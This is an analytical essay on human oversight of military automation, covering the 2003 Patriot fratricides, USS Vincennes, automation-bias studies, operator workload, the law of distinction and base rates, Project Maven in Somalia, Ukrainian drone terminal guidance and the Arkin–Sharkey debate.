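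Rare failures are the hardest to catch, partly because operators get little practice at catching them. If software misclassifies one object in 1,000 and an operator reviews ten a day, the operator will see a mistake about every 100 days. When errors are this rare, most of the decisions an operator stops can be correct ones. If the operator stops 90 percent of the software's wrong decisions and 2 percent of its correct ones, about 96 percent of the stopped decisions will have been correct.

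| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Wrong ones stopped | Correct ones stopped | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

The operator is equally skilled in both rows. With the more reliable machine, however, 24 out of 25 vetoes are mistakes, and each mistaken veto could let a real missile through. Commanders who see this will discourage vetoes, and operators will learn not to use them. Their trust in the machine is reasonable as long as it remains that reliable, but it leaves them badly prepared if the machine performs worse in a new place.

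### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot crews faced this problem during the invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three aviators. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with destroying eight missiles and possibly a ninth.

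Two errors in 11 engagements is an error rate of 18 percent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 percent, but even 2 percent would be too high for crews trained to trust the system without question.

The first aircraft, on the night of 22 to 23 March, was a British Tornado. According to The Cove, the radar crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The crew therefore had reason to think their radar was the target. The software had checked the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent against criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them.

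The Patriot crew also queried the aircraft's transponder, as procedure required. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the transponder had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure and that the transponder had appeared to be working to the Tornado's crew. The Patriot battery was operating on its own because of the state of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily get outside information that might have corrected their understanding of the situation. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the Patriot crew was inexperienced.

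Accounts of the available time differ, partly because they measure different things. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) gives a 15-second veto period for both losses, which covers only the operator's decision. More time would have helped only if the crew could have used it to reach someone who knew where the Tornado was.

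Accounts also differ on whether the crew had to approve each shot (in the loop) or could only veto it (on the loop). Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say both aircraft were lost while the system was in a mode that fires unless someone objects. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley says the battery involved in the second loss was in automatic mode, so the confirmed shot was probably the one at the Tornado. If so, requiring human approval did not save the aircraft, because the person approving the shot saw the same wrong label.

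US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry's list of contributory factors, published by the UK Ministry of Defence, includes the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's isolated operation. People other than the crew had settled most of the listed factors before that night.

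After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, and this improvised safeguard contributed to the second loss.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it.

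According to the later, more exact account, the original track did not come from an aircraft at all. Short accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, describe the system as misclassifying the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped. A crew member who looked up the F/A-18's flight plan would have had no obvious reason to connect it with the missile on the screen.

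An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight. The system contained evidence against the track, but the director would have had to find, interpret and act on it during the interceptor's short flight.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but crews would often have had too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting.

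### Hawley's findings on training and the middle ground

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team answered that the problem started long before the crews went on duty.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where allied aircraft also fly. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement while the computer handles the rest.

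The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use this mode, but changed its mind after the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less, although operational tests had shown that the software misclassified objects. Operators learned little of this. According to Hawley, the organisation's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

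Training consisted largely of fixed drills, and crews qualified by carrying them out correctly. The drills prepared crews for familiar situations, which the software could usually handle, but gave them little practice with the confusing cases for which the Army had kept a person at the console.

Hawley calls the range between manual control and full, reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground." In this range, the machine works well enough that operators lose most of their practice, but they must still step in at critical moments. Making the machine more reliable reduces the number of failures but leaves operators less ready for those that remain. Designers can leave the middle ground by giving people more of the work or by making the machine reliable enough to run without them. In 2017, Hawley thought the technology was not yet good enough for the second option, and AI has improved a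 great deal since. But a better classifier would still have had no transponder signal from the Tornado, and the interference could also have given it false data.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a paper drafted in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the Army's own board also criticised the drills and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board recommended a greater role for operators and training that included surprises.

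The strongest alternative explanation is technical. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, or a working transponder, might have saved the Tornado even with a poorly trained crew. Such fixes cost less than years of training and work however quickly the crew must decide, so they should come first. But they can only remove known faults, and the two losses involved different faults.

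### USS Vincennes

Crews can also fail by disregarding correct data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would fit an attack. Kahn and colleagues point to the extreme stress in the ship's control room. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, the gun battle was still going on, and an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier.

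The first mistake probably arose when an operator picked up a military transponder signal from another aircraft at the airport and attributed it to the airliner. Once people expected a fighter, they interpreted later reports to fit. The display made this easier because it showed altitude as a number on a small separate readout, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. That comparison takes only seconds, but several people were also dealing with a battle at sea during that time.

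The crew of the USS Vincennes had seven minutes, which is far more than a Patriot crew may have and enough for every step in the earlier table. They sent radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. But they had no one with the time and authority to question the shared belief that the aircraft was a fighter.

The Vincennes crew should have trusted their system more, so the Patriot case alone does not support a general rule of trusting automation less. The cases differ partly in the kind of information the systems reported. The altitude shown on the Vincennes was measured by a working radar, whereas Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" classification was inferred from broad criteria and a missing reply. A display that clearly separates measurements from inferences would help operators judge which information to doubt.

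### Experiments with imperfect aids

Accidents have many causes, so researchers have used simulations to vary the automation while keeping the task the same. In the battlefield experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), described earlier, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy, while a plain list of facts did not. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* offers an explanation. People given a list of facts still have to judge each option, and they can see the raw data while they do it. People given a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives.

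An aid can improve average results and still cause mistakes that people would not have made alone. Suppose an operator chooses correctly 70 percent of the time without help, 90 percent when the aid is right, and 40 percent when it is wrong. With an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, the operator's accuracy rises to 80 percent. With one that is right 60 percent of the time, it stays at 70 percent. A commander might accept the better aid for assigning supply trucks, but for choosing targets, the commander also needs to know what happens when the aid is wrong.

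*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also tended to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information, the second of four stages, to selecting actions, the third. This supports the case for automating the early stages first. However, the analysis summarised which effects were statistically significant and did not estimate an average effect size.

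An experiment on time-critical targeting shows how hard it can be to measure the rare errors that matter most. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking targets on a changing schedule. Most had military experience. Three people used each version of the software:

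- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that warned of busy periods and suggested changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice

Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes to the plan and one with 13. In the busier session, participants using the version with automatic firing scored significantly better than those using the version with suggestions, but not significantly better than those using the two simpler versions. The suggestions did the most harm because people tried to use them to perfect the whole schedule and fell behind on immediate tasks.

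The researchers also cancelled some targets during the sessions to see whether people would destroy them anyway. They did so eight times, seven of them in the busier session, which is evidence that a faster pace leads to more wrong strikes. The report's executive summary links automatic firing to more of these errors, but the detailed results show no significant difference between the versions (*p* = 0.878). With only three people per version and eight errors, the experiment was very unlikely to detect a moderate difference.

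Other studies reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also weigh against relying on a veto. Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones had better performance and situation awareness when the software needed their approval. In an experiment by Dunlap, however, operators got used to approving the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacks on things that were not targets increased. Requiring approval gives people a better chance to catch mistakes, but it helps less once they approve out of habit.

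Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how experience with AI affects trust in it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could leave soldiers more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

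More substantial training may still not stop people from following wrong automated advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors to diagnose written cases with optional advice from a language model. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. Average accuracy was 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second, although all the doctors had completed training in the use of AI. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this study, but the researchers planted these errors to begin with. The result is therefore about how people respond to a mistake, and better models do not necessarily change that response.

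### How many systems one person can supervise

Commands also want each operator to supervise more machines. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared simulation studies to see how many vehicles one person could manage. Software kept the vehicles stable in all the studies, so the differences in that number came from the tasks left to the operator.

| Work left to the operator | Most vehicles |
|---|---|
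| Steer a drone along its route and watch its sensors | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot for the route or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Approve or change the software's plans | 4–5 |
| Set goals for munitions that coordinate among themselves | 8 |
| Redirect cruise missiles that fly themselves | 12 |

A commander cannot apply these numbers directly as limits. The researchers assigned levels of automation to the studies afterwards, and most studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In one study that measured the effects of missed targets and delays, the best number of combat drones was two to four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five. The two largest numbers also came from weapons that fly one way at high speed, which leaves little time for a person to intervene.

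A simple formula explains why more automation increases capacity. If a vehicle can work alone for *N* seconds and then needs *I* seconds of attention, one person can supervise about

1 + *N* / *I*

vehicles. A drone that works alone for four minutes and needs 30 seconds of attention allows nine per operator. But the operator must also remember what each drone was doing. If that takes another 30 seconds at every switch, the number falls to five.

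Mitchell and colleagues found that 63 percent of the waiting time in the calmer session of their experiment, and 72 percent in the busier one, arose because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Waiting while the operator dealt with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 percent, so faster controls would have removed only a small part of the delay. Automation that lets each drone work alone for longer can let one operator supervise more drones, but it also gives the operator longer to lose track of them.

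Soldiers who supervise automated systems often have other duties. The work on adaptive automation describes simulations in which radio communication and local security left soldiers little capacity to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle. An operator who can manage five drones in a quiet laboratory may manage fewer from a moving vehicle under fire.

Emergencies also arrive unevenly. Five drones that each need one minute of attention per hour take up only 8 percent of an operator's time. But if jamming affects all five at once and each needs a decision within two minutes, the operator can deal with only two in time, at a minute each. The command has to base the number of drones per operator on such moments, or make sure the other three can safely wait.

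### Training, displays and forced checks

The Army changed its training after 2003. Instructors now use situations like those in Iraq and teach operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was still not much longer and that the Army moved people to new jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes continued, especially when events departed from the script.

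*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a trial of more demanding training with an operational Patriot unit, in which experts coached participants through repeated, deliberate practice. The results were positive, and the Army let units buy the additional equipment but did not reorganise its training around the method. Operators need several years to reach even an intermediate level of expertise, so better simulators will have limited value if the Army reassigns people before then.

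Simulators can familiarize operators with rare failures by presenting one every shift instead of every few months, but they can only present failures their designers have imagined. Instructors also need to count how often operators block the system's correct decisions, as with planted errors in image review.

Displays can also show how certain the software is. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with pilots using an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. For Patriot, a useful display might have shown that the Tornado fitted broad criteria and had sent no transponder reply, so the label rested partly on missing evidence. A single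 confidence score would have been less useful, because software with poor criteria can give a wrong label a high score.

A *forced check* makes people do something before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several, including one that required people to choose an answer before seeing the AI's. The checks reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Participants were choosing ingredients for healthier meals, under far less pressure than operators face in an air attack.

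Patriot now has a simpler forced check, called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby and removed the ambiguous order that led to the loss of the F/A-18. But consent can become a habit, as in Dunlap's experiment. A stronger check would require the operator to identify one piece of evidence the software had not used, such as the flight schedule. Based on the times in the first table, that could take most of a minute, so it suits suspected aircraft better than ballistic missiles.

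### Automation that adapts to workload

A command can vary the level of automation during a shift instead of keeping it fixed. In *adaptive automation* the system controls when it takes over a task, and in *adaptable automation* the operator does. The purpose is to help people when they are busy and leave them enough work to stay in practice when they are not. Fixed automation often does the opposite. For example, an aircraft's flight computer may need reprogramming in the last minutes before landing, when the pilots are already busiest.

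Parasuraman and colleagues tested the adaptive approach with people who supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages. Participants also had to notice when symbols changed on a map, which served as a continuing measure of their situation awareness. One group identified the drone's targets by hand. In the second group, software took over that work at a fixed point. In the third, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes.

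Both automated groups then noticed more changes than the manual group and reported a lower workload. The adaptive group noticed the most changes. In a separate study by Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when an aid appeared only during heavy traffic than when it was always on.

These results are encouraging for tasks that last many minutes. But performance measures can take tens of seconds to several minutes to show that a person is struggling, and a missile may arrive before then. Measures of heart rate or brain activity could respond faster, but when Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2007, nobody had shown that they worked reliably in the field. Automation that switches itself on and off can also confuse operators who, like the tactical director in 2003, do not know which mode it is in.

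Letting the operator choose the mode makes the system more predictable but adds a decision at the busiest time. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore suggest setting the conditions before the mission. For most tasks, the software would ask permission to take over, or announce that it will take over unless someone objects. It would start without asking only when the crew needs immediate protection. On a ship, the crew could agree that automatic fire starts when several fast, low missiles appear in a sector closed to aircraft, and that a clear signal announces the change. An officer can check that rule against the day's flight schedule in the morning, when there is far more than 15 seconds to find a mistake.

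## Distinguishing combatants from civilians

An officer can write a rule in advance for identifying anti-ship missiles, because very little else flies at 300 metres per second just above the waves, but nobody can write a similar rule for combatants. International humanitarian law bases a person's protection on role and conduct, and a fighter and a farmer may look the same from the air.

### Whom soldiers may attack

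*Distinction* is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Its main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts distinction as customary law, which binds every state.

The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to a party's armed forces or to certain militias and volunteers who fight alongside them. With some exceptions, soldiers may attack enemy combatants, even those who are asleep or retreating. They may not attack the other side's medics and chaplains, who often wear its uniform. They also may not attack anyone who has clearly signalled surrender, is a prisoner, or is too badly wounded or sick to fight, unless that person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

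Civilians lose their protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do so. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, published guidance on what counts as direct participation. An act has to meet all three of its conditions:

- The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
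- The harm would follow directly from the act, or from a combined operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The act is designed to support one side at the expense of another.

Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to guns in action is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port is not. A drone overhead would record the same truck in both cases. The ammunition is a lawful target on both trips, but on the trip to the port the attacker has to weigh the driver's death as that of a civilian.

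The ICRC and the United States also disagree about when members of non-state armed groups lose protection from attack. The ICRC holds that members lose it only for as long as their continuing job is to fight, so the group's cooks and fundraisers keep it. The United States holds more broadly that membership in the group can be enough to lose protection. Two allied militaries could therefore label the same cook differently, each acting lawfully under its own interpretation of the law, and a developer would have to know which view to follow before labelling images.

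### Doubt, precaution and proportionality

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that this rule applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In its law of war manual, the US Department of Defense used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. Since 2023 the manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts gives a percentage, so a developer cannot learn from the law what confidence score justifies an attack.

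Attackers must also take *precautions* by doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate how many people are in a building, but the law provides no formula for weighing their lives against the destruction of a radar.

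Feasibility depends on the circumstances, including military ones, so the source of the deadline matters here too. A crew with eight seconds to act has no time to make inquiries, but a headquarters that skips a check on a factory to meet its own daily quota has a much weaker excuse, although its lawyers could reply that keeping up the tempo is a military consideration. Just Security, writing about the duty of constant care for civilians, argues that militaries need to be able to interpret an algorithm's outputs in light of its design and training data, because otherwise they will struggle to recognise a developing pattern of civilian harm.

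### What sensors record

A camera records shape, colour and movement, a thermal camera records heat, and a radio receiver can locate a phone. But a person's legal status depends on facts that these sensors may not detect, such as whether the person belongs to an armed group, what they do in it, or why they are carrying a rifle.

Even a rifle can be hard to identify in an image. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a rifle is about nine pixels long and less than one pixel wide, much like the handle of a spade. A closer camera solves that problem, but in many countries shepherds, shopkeepers and guards carry guns, so a clear picture of a rifle does not prove that its owner is a combatant. Conversely, some fighters wear ordinary clothes. Feigning civilian status to kill or capture an enemy is a war crime, but it happens, and software that learns to recognise fighters dressed as civilians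 will tend to flag civilians as well.

Trees, roofs and smoke can hide a crucial detail, such as a child in the back seat or a raised hand. They also interrupt tracking. If a known fighter and a neighbour enter a house and only the neighbour comes out, the software may label the neighbour as the fighter. Every later image of the neighbour will then seem to confirm where the fighter went.

A building's status can change while its roof looks much the same. In 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. The school had been inside a naval compound until a wall separated it from the rest between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images that Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

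Errors in the labels used for training can be hard to detect. A person who marks trucks in a photograph can usually see whether the marks are right, but someone who marks people as combatants is often recording an intelligence analyst's guess. Suppose analysts label 100 men as combatants and are right about 80 of them. Software that reproduces every label will score 100 percent in a test against those labels but will be wrong about 20 men. Any system that scores individuals as suspected militants, as Israel's Lavender did in Gaza, has this problem.

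Records of past strikes can make it harder to distinguish combatants from civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' concern that relaxed American targeting standards could lead to more dead civilians being counted as combatants. Software trained on such records would learn to select more people like those civilians, and the records of the resulting strikes would appear to confirm its selections.

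### The base rate

When combatants are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more civilians than combatants. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are combatants. A classifier that correctly identifies 95 percent of each group flags 95 combatants. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Only about 16 percent of the people it flags are combatants, so anyone who treated a flag as permission to attack would attack about five civilians for every combatant.

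If the classifier flagged only 0.1 percent of civilians and still found 95 combatants, it would flag about ten civilians, and 91 percent of its flags would be right. The simplest way to flag fewer civilians is to raise the score at which the software flags someone, but this also misses more combatants. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier in the first row of the table below would find only about 58 combatants at a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of civilians.

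| Classifier and place | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on each group, 10,000 people | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Same classifier, stricter threshold | 58 | 10 | 85% |
| Better classifier, wrong on 0.1% of civilians | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| First classifier, trench with 100 combatants and 100 civilians | 95 | 5 | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same software, but in the last row half the people are combatants. Good results at a front line therefore do not show that the software will work well in a town, even if it recognises individuals equally well in both places.

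A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If another method also classifies 95 percent of each group correctly and its errors are independent of the first method's, about 90 combatants and 25 civilians will be flagged by both. But if the first method mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle, a second method that uses a similar camera will probably make the same mistake.

A soldier who assessed every resident and was right 95 percent of the time would also wrongly suspect 495 civilians. But soldiers usually start from a report of gunfire or a particular house, so combatants make up a larger share of the people they assess. Software that searches an entire district lacks that advantage unless its users restrict the search first.

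A developer also cannot claim an error rate of 0.1 percent without testing it. As with the audit of discarded alerts, the system would have to classify about 3,000 civilians without a mistake. Testers would have to know that all 3,000 were civilians and repeat the test wherever people dress, travel or farm differently.

### Tests of perception models

Public tests mostly measure whether software can find or name objects, which is easier than determining a person's status, but they show how much performance can depend on place. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes a test in which software learns to classify buildings and land from older satellite images and then classifies newer ones. A standard model classified about 53 percent of the newer images correctly overall, but only about 32 percent of those from Africa. Vision models have improved greatly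 since then, but users still have to measure how performance differs between regions before relying on a model in a new one.

Maven's early models had similar trouble. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first generation detected objects with an accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. These figures come from Manson's book and are cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Maven's later recognition rates for tanks in Ukraine do not show how well the software could pick out a militia member in a market, because tanks are large, armed and hardly ever civilian.

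An enemy will also try to look unfamiliar to the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes a test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot's camera undetected after its software had been trained for days to recognise people. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The software had been trained on people walking normally, whereas a human guard would have been suspicious of a moving tree even without recognising the person inside it.

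Newer models that combine images and language probably deserve suspicion too. They can describe a scene, so they may recognise a funeral or a man with his hands up, which older detectors could not do. It is much harder to test whether they can tell a fighter from a civilian. Researchers would need footage of people whose status was later established by other means, and militaries publish hardly any. The 95 percent in the example above is therefore a generous assumption rather than a measured rate.

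### Maven in Somalia

Without such tests, investigators have looked at what happened to civilians after the software arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of its investigation with The Intercept, reports that Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. American forces there were fighting insurgents, chiefly the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Airwars compared its records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after.

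| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for about 19. The rise from one in seven strikes to one in five could easily be due to chance, because there were only 64 strikes in the first period.

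The counts also depend on sources of varying quality. Airwars draws on news reports, military statements, other monitoring groups, official replies to information requests and Somali social media. An appendix to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) lists 329 likely strikes from these records, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The command counted far fewer deaths. In 2019 it maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes.

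Even perfect counts could not show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) records a sharp rise in reported strikes after this order. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

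The timing makes these causes hard to separate. Airwars' first period combines about 15 months under the strict rule with nine under looser ones, and its second period falls entirely after the change. Monthly counts split at both March and December 2017 would give a better comparison, though not a conclusive one.

Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and the military may not know either. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in particular strikes. The analysts who first tried Maven in Somalia soon stopped using it, so it may have played no part in many later strikes.

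In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they also give little reason to believe that Maven made strikes less accurate. If Maven increased the number of deaths, it most likely did so by helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes.

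A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A surviving passenger, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm and said the attack had killed two friends who were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle about 300 metres from the raid, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. The commander may have feared reinforcements and had little time to check, but the detection gave no information about who was inside.

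### Ukrainian drones and the lost radio link

In Ukraine, jamming often leaves a person too little time to judge whether a target is a combatant or a civilian. In both armies, pilots use live video to steer small first-person-view drones that carry explosives. Jammers, hills and buildings tend to break the radio link near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy.

*Terminal guidance* lets the drone finish the attack even if its link to the pilot fails. The pilot selects an object on the screen, and the software finds the same pattern in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with such software at around 70 to 80 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those that a pilot flies all the way.

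If the pilot selects a soldier from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the attack takes 20 seconds. If the link fails halfway, nobody can call off the attack during the last ten seconds. In that time a passer-by 14 metres away could walk up beside the soldier, or the soldier could drop the weapon and raise both hands. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut did gesture to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators dropped a note telling him to follow it.

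Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, so ten seconds without control is not new. The pilot has at least looked at this particular target moments earlier. The risk increases when the software has to do more than follow the target.

| What the drone does after losing the link | What its software has to determine |
|---|---|
| Continues toward the object the pilot selected | Where that object is now |
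| Looks for the object again after losing sight of it | Whether an object it finds is the same one |
| Searches an area for any target of a given type | Whether an object is a lawful target |

If a soldier runs behind a house and someone else comes out, a drone that searches again for a target it has lost may attack the wrong person, even though a pilot approved the original target. A drone that searches an area has to distinguish combatants from civilians by itself. That may be acceptable for tanks along an empty stretch of front, where the type of object is nearly enough to identify a military target. In a village, the software would have to make the judgment that sensors are least able to support.

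The enemy imposes the deadline by jamming, but a command can sometimes delay or remove it. Both armies also fly drones that unroll many kilometres of optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps the picture until the end of the flight, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break. Another drone can relay the radio signal over a hill. Where neither is possible, planners can program the drone to abort if it loses the link near houses. They would lose some drones and some targets, but they would avoid attacks on people whom nobody has looked at.

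### Arkin and Sharkey

Keeping a person in control protects civilians only if that person makes better decisions than the machine would. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually do better. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, feels neither fear nor anger, and need not force new information into an expected pattern, as the crew of the Vincennes did. He also cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating them.

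Past human mistakes support part of this case. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, describe an American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed 42 patients and staff, and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. Before the Kabul strike, the Americans had followed the aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken water containers for explosives.

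Arkin proposes an *ethical governor*, a program that checks each attack before the weapon can fire. It blocks any attack that a rule forbids or that no order requires. In one simulation based on a real incident, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because of the location. The governor relied on the simulation to identify the people as Taliban and the place as a cemetery. If it had wrongly received "fighters in a field", it would have applied its rules correctly and permitted the attack.

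Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and one of Arkin's main critics, concentrates on this step. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that robots lack adequate sensors, that no one has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and that machines do not understand situations well enough to judge when force is wrong. His examples include insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry empty rifles. He also doubts that a court could hold anyone properly responsible for a robot's unlawful killing.

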